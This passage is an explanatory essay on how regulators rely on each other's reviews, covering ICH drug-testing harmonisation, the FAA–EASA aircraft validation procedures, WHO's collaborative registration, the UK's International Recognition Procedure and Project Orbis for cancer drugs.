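Lembit Rägo, who headed CIOMS, an international body for medical research organizations, credited ICH with reducing duplication but proposed that it set up a fund for academic research into the effects of its guidelines. He wrote that this would move ICH from decisions based on expert opinion toward decisions based on evidence.

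Stability testing would be a good place to start. It was the most urgent topic when ICH began, because companies had to run many studies of the same product to satisfy different markets. ICH published the final version of its replacement guideline on November 26, 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. Researchers could compare the number of stability studies in applications filed before and after each regulator adopts the new guideline.

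### Whether industry lowered the bar

The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed, by contrast, criticized the same reductions in animal testing in *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), which examined the toxicology standards that ICH set in the 1990s. They argued that regulators and large drug companies had used the language of innovation and scientific progress to justify weaker safety testing. Patients were supposed to gain from faster access to better drugs, but Abraham and Reed found this highly implausible because easier testing does not by itself make new drugs more useful.

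The way ICH worked at the time gave outsiders reason for suspicion. Industry associations had helped found it, and IFPMA housed its secretariat in Geneva. Outsiders also could not easily follow its arguments. RAPS's *ICH looks to increase transparency of its activities* said that ICH released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts of its meetings and called it "something of an opaque organization". ICH began publishing agendas, meeting reports and work plans in 2013.

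ICH's defenders reply that many of the old tests gave regulators little useful information and used animals needlessly. In cancer studies, for example, companies had been giving animals the highest dose they could tolerate, which could be far beyond what a patient would receive. ICH let companies stop at a dose that produced 25 times the human exposure. Some of the changes were also compromises between regulators who already disagreed. The FDA had wanted 12-month studies in non-rodents and Europe had accepted six-month ones, so the nine-month standard was a reduction only for the FDA.

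Fewer tests don't necessarily mean less safety, but using fewer animals is not evidence that safety held up. Settling the question requires checking whether the dropped tests would have caught anything the remaining ones missed. ICH later did something close to this for the two-year cancer study in rats. Companies predicted the outcome from other data before the results were in, regulators made their own predictions, and both were then compared with the actual results. After eight or nine years of this, ICH drafted an addendum that lets companies skip the rat study for some drugs. This comparison is a much better answer to Abraham and Reed's criticism than a general appeal to progress, although it covers only one test and came long afterward.

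Another complaint is that rich countries wrote the rules and poorer ones had to accept them. For ICH's first two decades, three wealthy regions made its decisions, even as regulators elsewhere began using its guidelines. ICH opened up gradually, letting regional groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America observe its working groups from 2004 and experts from outside the founding regions join them from 2011.

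The 2015 reform gave newcomers a vote, and some have since gained more influence. Regulators from China, Singapore and South Korea joined the Management Committee in 2018, and Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee* reports that Brazil's regulator was also elected to it. The working groups changed more slowly. In May 2021, 441 of their 759 experts came from the founding members plus Canada and Switzerland, and 64 came from observers. Small agencies may not have staff to spare for years of drafting meetings.

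The entry rules also limit what a new member can influence. Before joining, a regulator is expected to have implemented three guidelines, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and good clinical practice. It must then plan to adopt five more within five years, including the CTD. It therefore accepts much that others wrote before it had a vote. But new members can vote on revisions, and ICH has revised two of the three entry guidelines since the reform. Brazil could vote on E6(R3) in 2025, and Nigeria and South Africa had joined in time for the 2026 annex.

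## How the FAA and EASA validate each other's aircraft approvals

ICH leaves each regulator to decide how much of another's review to use. For aircraft, the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out which approvals each agency accepts outright, which it approves without a technical review, and which it may examine itself.

The FAA and EASA validate each other's aircraft approvals under procedures that implement the US–EU aviation safety agreement, signed in 2008 and effective from May 2011. Validation is the importing agency's process for approving a design that the other agency has certified or is certifying. Each agency's role depends on where the designer is based. For a Boeing airliner, the FAA is the certificating authority, which approves the design first or takes the lead. EASA is the validating authority, which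 decides whether to approve the design for Europe based on the FAA's work. For an Airbus, they swap roles.

The FAA and EASA have different rules, so someone has to check that a Boeing aircraft meets the European rules as well as the American ones. Most of the procedures concern how much of this extra checking EASA leaves to the FAA.

### How the agencies cut repeated review

By September 2015, the date of Revision 5 of their procedures, the FAA and EASA were already accepting some of each other's approvals with no technical involvement and planning to check a sample afterward. But Revision 5 still had separate rules for new designs, modifications and repairs.

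That June, the Bilateral Oversight Board, the senior body under the agreement, had asked for a plan to reduce the work further. According to the FAA, the board wanted a "20% level of involvement" in validation by 2022. EASA described the target as cutting the time and cost of validation to 20 percent of the 2011 level. These goals are not quite the same, because an agency can get involved in fewer projects but spend longer on each. The agencies approved a plan in February 2016.

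The FAA and EASA signed Revision 6 in Ottawa in September 2017 and allowed six months to train staff before it took effect, Aviation Today (2017) reported. EASA's *FAQ n.44038* (2018) describes the main change as a common approval path for all design changes, with the three routes that the agencies still use. Revision 6 also extended automatic acceptance to all repair designs and removed the last restrictions on accepting equipment built to a published standard. An agency that wanted a technical review now had to write a work plan defining its scope, Aviation Today noted. Under FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures Amendment 1* (2018), some low-risk changes needed no application.

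Revision 7 took effect on November 18, 2023, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*, and keeps the same structure. In June 2025 the FAA and EASA amended it, mostly to simplify the paperwork for exported parts. The amendment also makes it easier to import a small used aircraft into Europe with an American modification already installed. If the company behind the modification can't or won't apply to EASA, EASA can now approve a low-risk modification for that one aircraft after a short check.

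The agencies have made less progress with whole aircraft. EASA and the FAA's *Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap* (2023) concludes that the 2016 plan achieved its major goals, but lists validating new aircraft without a technical review as unfinished. The agencies now aim to define criteria for small piston aircraft by 2026 and for small turbine aircraft, turbine engines and small helicopters in 2027 or later. The roadmap gives no date for airliners. EASA's *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (2024), a letter to the FAA, records an agreement to limit the validating authority's involvement in lower-risk projects for small aircraft and helicopters and concentrate on innovative ones. In 2026 the agencies agreed to expand their cooperation on approvals and to align how they approve advanced aviation technologies, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

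### The three routes

The route depends mainly on whether a project is Basic or Non-Basic. The validating authority does no technical review for Basic projects but may do one for Non-Basic projects.

| Route | What takes it | What the validating authority does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, repair designs, equipment built to a published standard, and Basic changes by the certificate holder that leave the certificate as it is | Nothing. It receives no application and issues no certificate | None needed |
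| Streamlined validation | Basic projects that need a new or revised certificate | Checks that the application is complete and issues its own certificate | 15 working days for a design change, 20 for a type certificate |
| Technical validation | Non-Basic projects | May review the aspects of the design that made the project Non-Basic | No overall limit |

Acceptance covers the many minor changes that manufacturers make to aircraft already in service. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or other safety characteristics. When Boeing makes a minor change, the FAA approves it against both American and European requirements, and EASA treats it as approved. EASA also accepts most FAA-approved replacement parts, with stricter conditions for critical components.

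In streamlined validation, the certificating authority sends a description of the product, a copy of its certificate, any changes to operating limits and a statement that the product meets the validating authority's requirements. The validating authority can ask for missing documents but must accept the technical conclusions. The 15- or 20-day limit starts when the validating authority has a complete application. The 20-day limit applies to very few products, because only piston engines and propellers, not complete aircraft, can get a Basic type certificate.

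Acceptance and streamlined validation are therefore forms of recognition, while technical validation is a form of reliance.

### What makes a project Non-Basic

Every new aircraft design is Non-Basic, and so is a new turbine engine. A new piston engine or propeller is Non-Basic only if it needs an exemption or some other special treatment under the rules. A major change to an existing design becomes Non-Basic if any of the following is true:

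- It touches a subject on the validating authority's list of Safety Emphasis Items.
- It needs a new or amended exemption, special condition or finding of equivalent safety. A special condition is an extra rule for a novel feature that the existing standards don't cover.
- The certificating authority classifies it as "significant", which generally means that the changed product must meet newer rules.
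- It affects certain mandatory safety orders that the validating authority issued.
- The applicant wants to show compliance by a method that the two agencies haven't already agreed on.
- It uses technology that is new to the validating authority.
- It uses existing technology in a way that calls the principles behind it into question.
- It affects noise or emissions in ways that the procedures specify.
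- It appreciably affects European data on matters such as crew training, simulators and which equipment may be out of order on a flight.
- The certificating authority decides to treat it as Non-Basic for any other reason.

"New" means new to the agency as a whole. If an EASA team has never seen a type of cockpit display but its colleagues have approved one, the team can't call it new technology. EASA's managers are supposed to tell the team about the earlier project.

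The applicant proposes a classification, the certificating authority decides whether it is right, and the validating authority must follow that decision. If the FAA calls a change Basic and EASA thinks it should have been Non-Basic, EASA must still issue its certificate on time, without a technical review. It can only mark the project for the later audits that the agencies use to maintain confidence in each other. If an audit shows that EASA was right, the agencies can clarify the criteria or train their staff. But EASA should not use the result to challenge the certificate unless it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

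This rule makes sense because a manufacturer couldn't count on the 15-day limit if EASA could reopen every classification. But it also means that the agency that approves a change decides whether the other agency reviews it. If the first agency misses what is novel about a change, it could both approve the change by mistake and exempt it from a second review. The written criteria reduce that risk, especially those that depend on a published list instead of a judgment about novelty.

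### Safety Emphasis Items and Significant Standards Differences

A Significant Standards Difference is a rule of the validating authority that has no counterpart in the certifying authority's rules, or that differs from its counterpart enough to matter in practice. To meet it, the manufacturer may have to change the design or the manuals, run extra tests, or accept a limit on how airlines use the aircraft. The agencies list these differences for particular versions of their rulebooks.

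*Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an idea of how many differences there are between the two agencies' rules. The FAA found 48 of its requirements for airliners missing from EASA's rules. EASA, comparing older versions of the rules, found 63 of its own missing from the FAA's. For example, EASA requires manufacturers to establish how volcanic ash would affect an aircraft, and the FAA has no equivalent rule. In other cases, both agencies have a rule but set different levels. The FAA requires an aircraft to be able to keep flying safely after its tail hits an 8-pound bird, while EASA's rule assumes a 4-pound bird. Boeing and Airbus told GAO that they design to whichever rule is stricter.

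A difference between FAA and EASA rules doesn't by itself justify a second review. The agencies expect to understand most of each other's differing rules well enough for the FAA to check a Boeing against a European rule and for EASA to check an Airbus against an American one.

Safety Emphasis Items are subjects where that confidence is incomplete, so the validating authority keeps an interest in them for a whole class of product. A subject may be listed because a new rule calls for engineering judgment and one of the agencies has rarely applied it, because the two agencies interpret a rule differently, because a risk stands out in safety data, or because the validating authority is trying to fix a known safety problem. EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* (2025) covers about 100 subjects for American airliners and other large aircraft.

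One entry concerns the cockpit indicators for flaps and other devices that add lift or drag. The two agencies have the same rule, so comparing the rulebooks could not have shown that they apply it differently. An accident investigation revealed that the FAA accepts the position of the pilot's lever as an indication of the device's position. EASA requires a signal from the device itself. The difference could matter if a flap jams after the pilot has moved the lever.

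Machine learning is also on the list. The usual ways of assuring aircraft software depend on engineers fully specifying what the system should do, which EASA notes may be impossible for a system that learns from data. EASA and an industry working group are still developing guidance, so a change that adds machine learning to an aircraft system is Non-Basic.

In December 2025 EASA added an entry on failures that could cause an aircraft to run off the runway, because the FAA uses different criteria to judge how serious such failures are. The agencies have worked out a common approach, and the entry does not apply to applicants who follow it.

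The agencies hope to shorten the lists by resolving differences in this way. The validating authority can also move a subject to a second part of its list when it is confident that the other agency understands its preferred method and will apply it correctly. Subjects in that part don't make a project Non-Basic. So far, the second part of EASA's list contains only some requirements for flights far from a suitable diversion airport. The 2023 roadmap called for shorter lists by 2024, yet EASA's December 2025 revision added three subjects and removed two. New rules and technology keep creating subjects on which the agencies have little shared experience.

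### Inside a technical validation

To get EASA's approval for a new airliner, Boeing would apply through the FAA. The application identifies which criteria make the project Non-Basic, describes the aircraft's novel features, proposes how Boeing will show that the aircraft meets European requirements, and lists the European customers and delivery dates. EASA has 10 working days to acknowledge the application and 30 to ask for anything missing. If EASA has no questions left after reading the application, it can skip the remaining steps and ask the FAA to certify that the aircraft complies.

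If not, EASA drafts a work plan and begins technical familiarization. In meetings that the FAA arranges and normally attends, EASA's specialists learn how the aircraft works and what methods and assumptions Boeing is using to show compliance. They don't yet review test plans or watch tests. EASA's pilots typically fly a new aircraft as well, to look for problems that nobody could have spotted before it flew, consider what training pilots will need and get to know an aircraft that EASA will have to oversee in service. These flights aren't meant to repeat the FAA's tests.

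EASA uses what it learns to finish the work plan, which lists the subjects it will examine and in what depth. Each subject must fall under one of the criteria that made the project Non-Basic. EASA's management approves the first version and any later expansion, and the FAA is supposed to challenge anything that doesn't meet the criteria. For every subject outside the plan, the FAA decides on EASA's behalf whether the aircraft meets European rules.

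Even when a subject is in the plan, EASA's specialists can't automatically read the test reports and other documents that show compliance. They need a reason, normally that the issue is new to EASA and calls for judgment, or that an accident or incident on a similar design has made it sensitive. They must put the reason in the plan and get management's approval. An unfamiliar test method makes a project Non-Basic so that EASA knows about it, but the agencies have agreed not to treat this as a standing reason to read the results.

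These limits keep EASA from repeating the FAA's work out of habit, but they also make it harder for EASA to find a problem that nobody suspects, because its specialists have to justify reading a document before they know what is in it. An EASA engineer could still ask for extra data, as the British did with the DC-10, because the procedures preserve each agency's right to information about a design. But the engineer would usually have to connect the request to a listed subject or another Non-Basic criterion.

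After finishing the work plan, EASA tells the FAA in writing that it is ready for a statement of compliance. The FAA then certifies that the aircraft meets the European requirements that apply to it, and EASA issues its own type certificate.

If the two project managers disagree, they take the matter to their own managers, who can pass it up level by level to the Certification Oversight Board, a committee of managers from both agencies. Specialists from the two agencies may also try to settle the underlying policy so that the same dispute doesn't come up again. If the problem affects Canada and Brazil, which also build large aircraft, a group of all four regulators can take it up.

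When the FAA and EASA disagree about what a rule means, the agency whose rule it is decides. EASA officials, however, told GAO that the certificating authority's interpretation should prevail unless the difference is on the list of Safety Emphasis Items. Perhaps the two accounts rarely conflict in practice, because EASA would seldom hear about a disagreement on a subject it wasn't reviewing. But a manufacturer in such a dispute would want to know which one applies.

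### One after the other, or both at once

Boeing could wait until the FAA had finished, or nearly finished, its certification before applying to EASA. This is called sequential validation. EASA would then see a mature design and settled test methods. But if no one had considered a European requirement during the original certification, Boeing might have to change the design or run new tests late in the process, when doing so is expensive.

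In a concurrent validation, Boeing applies to both agencies at once and aims for both approvals at about the same time. It can plan for European requirements while still designing the aircraft. The agencies can write joint papers on difficult questions, or agree on a single set of requirements that satisfies both rulebooks. They can also share work. For example, if Boeing tests a component in Europe, EASA might make the finding for both agencies. But EASA has to start with incomplete information, so its work plan may keep changing as the design does.

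A concurrent validation may also leave the agencies less independent of each other. Two agencies that develop a test method together will probably share any mistake in it. But a question from EASA early in the project can still change the design fairly cheaply, whereas at the end of a sequential validation, the aircraft would be finished and airlines would be waiting for delivery. Early involvement is probably better for catching problems that EASA's engineers know to look for, while a separate review afterward is probably better for catching mistakes in the method itself.

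### New seats and a new battery

Suppose a company in Texas designs a new seat layout for a Boeing 737 and wants to sell it to a European airline. The company doesn't hold the 737's type certificate, so it gets a supplemental type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a modification to an existing design. The seats face forward and attach to the existing floor tracks. They involve no new technology, special condition or Safety Emphasis Item, and they don't affect noise or crew training.

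The FAA confirms that the change is Basic and sends EASA a short description, a copy of its certificate and a statement that the modified aircraft meets European requirements. EASA checks that nothing is missing and issues its own supplemental certificate within 15 working days. If Boeing had designed the same layout under its own type certificate, and the certificate and its data sheet stayed the same, EASA wouldn't require an application.

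A small design change would alter the route. If the new seats don't fit the existing tracks, the company might mount them on adapter plates. This would make the project Non-Basic, because the plates are a Safety Emphasis Item: EASA and the FAA have different policies for making sure that they are as safe as the original mounting. Seats angled more than 18 degrees from the direction of flight are also a Safety Emphasis Item.

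Suppose Boeing wants to replace an airliner's backup battery with a large rechargeable lithium one. The project is Non-Basic for two reasons. First, it needs a special condition, because EASA's standards for large aircraft don't address the particular risks of lithium batteries. Second, lithium batteries are a Safety Emphasis Item, except for very small cells that meet certain standards and that the aircraft doesn't need for safe operation.

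EASA's specialists would learn how the battery works and what Boeing assumes about how it could fail. The work plan might cover the special condition and the tests that show whether a fire in one cell spreads to others. If these tests raised a new issue for EASA, or if a similar battery had caught fire in service, the specialists could justify reading the test report. They would have no such reason to check the strength of the shelf that holds the battery if its design is conventional, so the FAA would make that finding for them.

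If Boeing later put the same battery in another model, EASA could apply the same special condition. As long as the context was similar and nothing in the condition had to change, EASA would only need to do the paperwork. EASA would therefore spend most of its time on the first battery of this kind, when it has the most to learn.

### Who makes the findings that each agency accepts

Boeing employees usually make the FAA findings that EASA accepts about Boeing aircraft. According to GAO, the FAA has typically delegated at least 90 percent of the findings for a new airliner to the manufacturer's staff. These employees work in a company unit that acts on the FAA's behalf. Europe also depends heavily on manufacturers but gives them a different role, and each agency has agreed to recognize the other's system.

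| Question | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds that a design meets the rules? | The FAA is responsible but delegates most findings to a unit inside the manufacturer | The manufacturer's approved design organization |
| What does the agency oversee? | The unit's certification work | The certification work and the design process |
| Can engineers approve their own design work? | The FAA allows it, though Boeing says its engineers don't | No |
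| How many company engineers sign each finding? | One | Two: the designer and a separate verification engineer |
| What does the agency check at the end? | That the package is complete, and the findings in high-risk areas, usually without a fresh look at their technical basis | The technical basis of a sample of high-risk findings |
| What happens if the company loses its approval? | It can continue, with FAA staff and individual designees making the findings | It has to stop its design and certification work |

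When EASA leaves a subject to the FAA, it therefore goes without the second signature and technical spot check it would expect for an Airbus. The FAA's finding may still be correct. GAO examined policies and procedures, and could not tell whether either system produced safer aircraft. It relied on EASA and Airbus for its account of the European system and did not verify how EASA's oversight worked in practice.

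When GAO reported, the FAA was already changing its certification system after the crashes of the 737 MAX, which EASA had also validated. The FAA planned to delegate less and to have more technical experts from outside a project review new designs.

### Projects, hours and fees

It is hard to tell how much work the agencies have saved. Under the procedures, each agency must count its validation projects and record how long each approval takes. It must also record the working hours for Non-Basic projects and the flight-test hours for new aircraft. These figures would show whether the agencies reached their 20 percent target for 2022, but the agencies don't appear to have published them. The 2023 roadmap reports success without giving any hours or costs.

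GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024) reports that American companies submitted almost 4,000 applications for validation abroad from 2019 to 2021, 75 percent of them to the EU, Canada, China, Japan and Brazil. Over the same period, the FAA carried out about 1,000 validations of foreign products. More than 90 percent of these products came from the EU, Canada and Brazil.

The FAA doesn't charge for validation, although Congress gave it the power to do so in 2018. EASA funds its certification work by charging manufacturers. Airbus told GAO that it paid about €2 million a year for each aircraft certification project. American companies have paid up to 95 percent of what it would cost EASA to certify a similar European product from the start, even though validation is meant to spare EASA most of that work.

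In June 2018 the FAA and EASA signed an agreement that made lower fees possible, according to AINonline's *FAA, EASA Sign Agreement To Lower Validation Costs* (2018). A decision of the Bilateral Oversight Board on the FAA's website provides for a reduction of about two-thirds in the annual fees that EASA charges for certificates of non-European designs. But in 2022 GAO reported that the board was still working on lower fees for some activities.

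All 14 manufacturers and trade groups that GAO interviewed for its 2024 report complained instead that validation times had become unpredictable in recent years because foreign regulators were asking for more data. They meant several regulators, including EASA, which declined to take part in the study. GAO couldn't test the complaint by comparing countries because the FAA's data weren't reliable enough. The FAA had also never evaluated whether validation as a whole was working. It accepted GAO's recommendation to set measurable goals and track progress toward them.

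## How medicines regulators use each other's reviews

A medicines regulator that uses another's review usually gets the assessment report and decides how much of the work behind it to accept. Medicines regulators rarely check a product against each other's rules, the way the FAA does for EASA. Four arrangements show how regulators can use these reports.

| Arrangement | What the second regulator starts from | Its deadline | What happens if it disagrees |
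|---|---|---|---|
| WHO collaborative registration procedure | WHO's reports on a product it has already assessed | 90 days | It can refuse, and tells WHO why |
| UK International Recognition Procedure | An approval by one of seven foreign regulators | 60 or 110 days | It can move the application to a slower route or refuse it |
| Project Orbis | A cancer drug that the FDA is reviewing or has just approved | Each regulator keeps its own | Each regulator decides for itself |
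| EU mutual recognition procedure | An approval by one member state | 90 days | It must show a potential serious risk to public health, and an EU decision can then bind every state involved |

### WHO's procedure for prequalified products

WHO assesses some medicines and publishes a list of those that UN agencies can buy, a process called prequalification. Most of the listed medicines are generics for diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. WHO can't authorize medicines, so the manufacturer of a prequalified medicine still needs a marketing authorization in every country where it wants to sell the medicine.

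The collaborative registration procedure, which WHO first piloted in June 2012, lets participating national regulators use WHO's assessments and inspections. WHO (2016) sets out the rules. The company applies to a participating regulator and allows WHO to share its reports. WHO then gives the regulator its full assessment and inspection reports, along with any laboratory results, through a restricted website. Each country normally names up to three officials who can log in and must sign a confidentiality undertaking, because much of the material is not public.

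The company's product must be the same one that WHO assessed. It must have the same technical file (normally in the Common Technical Document format), the same chain of manufacturing sites and processes, and the same specifications for the active ingredient and the finished product. Doctors and patients must also get the same essential information, such as the dose, warnings and shelf life. For medicines, the brand name and the language on the box can differ.

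The regulator then chooses how much to check. WHO suggests confirming that the product is the same as the one already reviewed, and assessing only what depends on local use, such as stability. It advises against repeating laboratory tests before registration, because the results are already in the package. The company still pays the usual national fee.

The regulator promises a decision within 90 days and should normally take no more than 60. The clock starts once it has both a valid application and access to WHO's reports, and stops while the company answers questions. If a regulator misses the deadline without a good reason, WHO can ask its head for an explanation but can't make the decision itself. The regulator can also disagree with WHO and refuse the product, or approve it with, for example, a different dose or stronger warnings. It has 30 days to tell WHO what it decided and why.

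According to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, the procedure cuts national registration to a median of 90 days, compared with about two years otherwise. The two-year figure is an estimate of how long the ordinary process takes and doesn't come from a matched group of products. Newer figures for diagnostic tests are similar, with 38 registrations taking 71 days on average (Kijo, 2025, *Updates from WHO*).

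The same update reports 105 registrations of diagnostic tests across 41 participating national regulators, an average of fewer than three each. Regulators can only register tests if manufacturers apply, and a manufacturer may see little reason to apply in a small, poor country even when approval takes only 71 days. The procedure also covers a limited range of products. Rethink Priorities estimates that only about 10 percent of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines are prequalified.

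Some prequalified products can't use the procedure. WHO explains that it has no full reports of its own to share on these products because it listed them on the basis of a well-resourced regulator's approval. WHO (2018) describes a parallel procedure for such products, in which the national regulator works from the other regulator's assessment and inspection reports.

A regulator that relies on other people's reports for years may lose the ability to write its own, or never acquire it. WHO responds that its reports help train national staff, and that regulators can take part in WHO assessments and inspections when resources allow. A finished report shows reviewers which problems WHO found, but joint assessments are probably better training because reviewers practise finding problems themselves.

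### The UK's International Recognition Procedure

Large regulators have started to rely on each other too. On January 1, 2024, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the International Recognition Procedure to companies that already have an approval from one of its reference regulators. These are the regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, plus the EMA and the national regulators of the European Economic Area. None of them has to accept a British approval in return. However, the MHRA's chief executive said in July 2026 that it was working toward easier approval in both directions with the United States and India (Krol, 2026, *MHRA aiming for closer medicines regulatory ties with India and United States*).

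The MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* is a form of reliance, despite its name, because British assessors carry out a "targeted assessment" and can reject an application if they find the evidence too weak.

The MHRA accepts only approvals that followed a full, standalone review, which prevents long chains of reliance. If Singapore approved a drug by relying on the FDA, for example, the company couldn't use that approval in Britain. Applicants must also tell the MHRA if another reference regulator has refused the same product, and why.

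The company, rather than the foreign regulator, has to supply the approval decision, every version of the assessment report, the approved product information and a list of any differences between the foreign file and the British one. MHRA's supplementary guidance on the *International Recognition Procedure* requires the reports to be in English and unredacted except for personal information.

An application then takes one of two routes. Route A takes 60 days with no pause, but the reference regulator must have approved the product within the past two years and the manufacturing process must be the same. Route B takes 110 days and is open to products approved within the past 10 years. At day 70 the MHRA can pause the review for up to 60 days while the company answers questions, and it has time to consult its outside advisers, the Commission on Human Medicines.

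An application goes to Route B if it has any of more than 20 features. These include a first-in-class active substance, a main trial without a comparison group, a conditional approval abroad, a gene or cell therapy, a factory that the reference regulator did not assess, and safety measures that apply only in the UK. The list serves much the same purpose as the Non-Basic criteria for aircraft.

If a major objection arises under Route A and the company can't resolve it within 60 days, the application may move to Route B. If major objections remain at the end of Route B, the MHRA asks the Commission for advice and switches to its ordinary 210-day timetable rather than refusing the application immediately.

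Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, argue that Route A could be a model for other countries if the UK cut back its exclusions. Mayer and Francer work for the drug company Eli Lilly, which would benefit. Their complaint is fair in that the excluded drugs are often the ones patients are waiting for most. But regulators also know least about these drugs, and the delay is modest. A company sent to Route B waits 50 days longer, or 110 if the MHRA pauses the clock for the full time.

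#### How fast the UK procedure is

In September 2026 the MHRA decided every recognition application on time, according to MHRA performance data, with a median of 60 days on Route A and 109 on Route B. For the reporting year that began in April, it decided 96 percent on time. Since no Route A application exceeded the 60-day maximum in September, at least half must have taken almost exactly that long. The MHRA seems to work to the deadline, so it might be able to decide faster if it had a reason to.

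Companies applying through the ordinary national route for established medicines waited a median of 200 days, more than three times as long as on Route A. For new active substances, the national route took a median of only 86 days, less than Route B. This second comparison is weak because the MHRA doesn't give the number of applications behind each median. It approved only 39 new medicines in all of 2025/26, so a single month probably includes only a few. Still, relying on a foreign review doesn't guarantee a faster decision than a well-staffed regulator can reach alone.

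Earlier decisions took longer. *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, by Wang, Zhang and Uddin, uses data on 456 decisions up to May 2025, obtained through a freedom of information request. Only 25 new active substances had gone through the procedure, 14 of them by Route B, and those 14 took an average of 184 days. This doesn't necessarily mean the target was missed, because an application that needs two weeks of initial checks, all 110 days and the full 60-day pause takes exactly 184 days. The abstract doesn't break the time down, so some decisions may also have been quick and others very late.

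Of those 14 drugs, 11 relied on the EMA, two on the FDA and one on Canada. This may be partly because unredacted FDA reports are hard to get. Skerritt and colleagues cite this difficulty and the shortage of translated Japanese reports as the reasons the EMA has become the main partner for reliance worldwide. They propose that the FDA stop redacting commercial secrets that belong to the company requesting the report. This seems sensible, since the company already knows them.

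The similarity between EU and UK rules also helps speed up British approvals. A British official told Citeline, for its article *UK's International Recognition Procedure*, that companies using the EMA as their reference could expect approval within 60 days, while others might wait longer. Medicines UK, the trade body for generic drugs, reported that 85 percent of applications based on EU approval finished in under three months, according to Pharmacy Business.

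But a British decision that relies on the EMA has to wait for the EMA to finish. All 11 drugs approved this way reached the EU market first, while Britain approved the three that relied on the FDA's or Canada's reviews before the EU did. A company that wants British approval quickly is therefore best served by whichever reference regulator finishes first, provided the company can get that regulator's reports.

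There is little sign so far that the procedure has reduced the MHRA's ability to review drugs itself. The agency's headcount rose from 1,416 in 2024 to 1,693 in 2026, and the agency still reviews some new drugs from scratch. Headcount is a crude measure, though, because it includes people who inspect factories and test vaccines. The number of assessors who have recently led a full review of a new drug would be a better measure.

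### Project Orbis

Companies can use the WHO and UK procedures only after another body has finished a review. The FDA started Project Orbis in May 2019 so that regulators could review the same cancer drug at about the same time. Australia and Canada joined from the start, and Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK followed. Japan became the ninth country on September 10, 2026, as Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The EMA is not a partner.

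The FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* describes how a review works. Either an FDA review team nominates an application or the company asks to take part. The drug should qualify for the FDA's priority review, which generally means it is safer or more effective than existing treatments. The FDA then asks which of its partners want to join. The company signs a letter for each country allowing the FDA to share information, and the company makes the final choice about where to apply.

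During the review, the regulators hold regular calls. The FDA shares its analysis of the data, and each regulator shows the others its questions before sending them to the company, or shortly afterward if they are urgent. The company sends its answers to every regulator that has the application, so it doesn't have to answer the same question several times in slightly different forms.

Each regulator still does its own review, on its own timetable, and writes its own label. The FDA can approve a drug while the company is still answering questions from Health Canada. If two regulators disagree, they make different decisions.

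How much the regulators really work together depends on when the company applies. Skerritt and colleagues describe three types:

- In Type A, the company applies to the FDA and the partner at roughly the same time.
- In Type B, the partner gets the application more than 30 days after the FDA.
- In Type C, the partner usually gets it after the FDA has approved the drug.

Under Orbis, partner regulators attend the FDA's review meetings in Types A and B. In Type C, they receive information about a review the FDA has already finished. Type C has become the most common, and much of the work is therefore closer to ordinary reliance than to joint review.

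#### Two drugs through Orbis

The first Orbis review covered the cancer drugs lenvatinib and pembrolizumab, used together to treat advanced endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines* records that the United States, Australia and Canada approved the combination on September 17, 2019, about four months after Orbis began.

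Even then, the three decisions differed. Canada approved the combination for a slightly different use, and the regulators found minor differences between their labels. All three approvals were provisional in some form. In July 2021, the FDA converted its approval into a regular one after a randomized trial of 827 patients found that those on the combination lived longer than those on chemotherapy.

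Approval dates aren't always so close together. According to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*, the first entirely new drug approved under Orbis was tucatinib, a breast cancer drug, which the FDA approved on April 17, 2020. Swissmedic approved it on May 26, less than six weeks later, and the EU authorized it in February 2021.

#### When the first approval is provisional

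Under the FDA's accelerated approval program, a company can start selling a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as shrinking tumors, but must then run another trial to confirm that patients benefit. Many of these decisions carry over to other countries through Orbis. Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs*, examined all 81 approvals that the FDA made through Orbis up to November 2023. Of these, 26 were accelerated approvals, and 26, not necessarily the same ones, were supported by a trial that was not randomized.

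One of the drugs was mobocertinib, for lung cancer. The FDA approved it after an early trial in which 28 percent of patients responded, and the UK approved it through Orbis. The confirmatory trial then found no clinical benefit. The US withdrawal came in October 2023, and the British one came months later, on March 8, 2024.

A regulator that waited for confirmatory trials would have kept mobocertinib, which failed its trial, off the market. It would also have kept the combination of lenvatinib and pembrolizumab from women with endometrial cancer for almost two years, and many of them would not have lived that long. Whether to take the risk of approving a drug early depends on what other treatments doctors can offer, which differs between countries. Canada and Australia have their own versions of conditional approval, so they can attach their own conditions when they follow the FDA in approving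 a drug early.

Partner regulators in Project Orbis also refuse some of the drugs. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator* (Zosso-Pavic and colleagues, 2024) compared cancer applications that Switzerland received in 2020 and 2021. Swissmedic approved 20 of 26 drugs or new uses in Orbis (77 percent) and 31 of 41 outside it (76 percent). Its reasons for differing from the FDA on Orbis applications included trials with no control group, patient groups that did not seem to benefit, and survival data that were still too limited.

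Swissmedic staff carried out the study with doctors in Geneva, so they were judging their own program. Still, these figures are reassuring, because Swissmedic would have approved nearly everything in Orbis if it had simply followed the FDA. The study's conclusion that Orbis made the two regulators agree more often is less convincing. They agreed on 21 of 26 Orbis applications (81 percent) and 31 of 41 others (76 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

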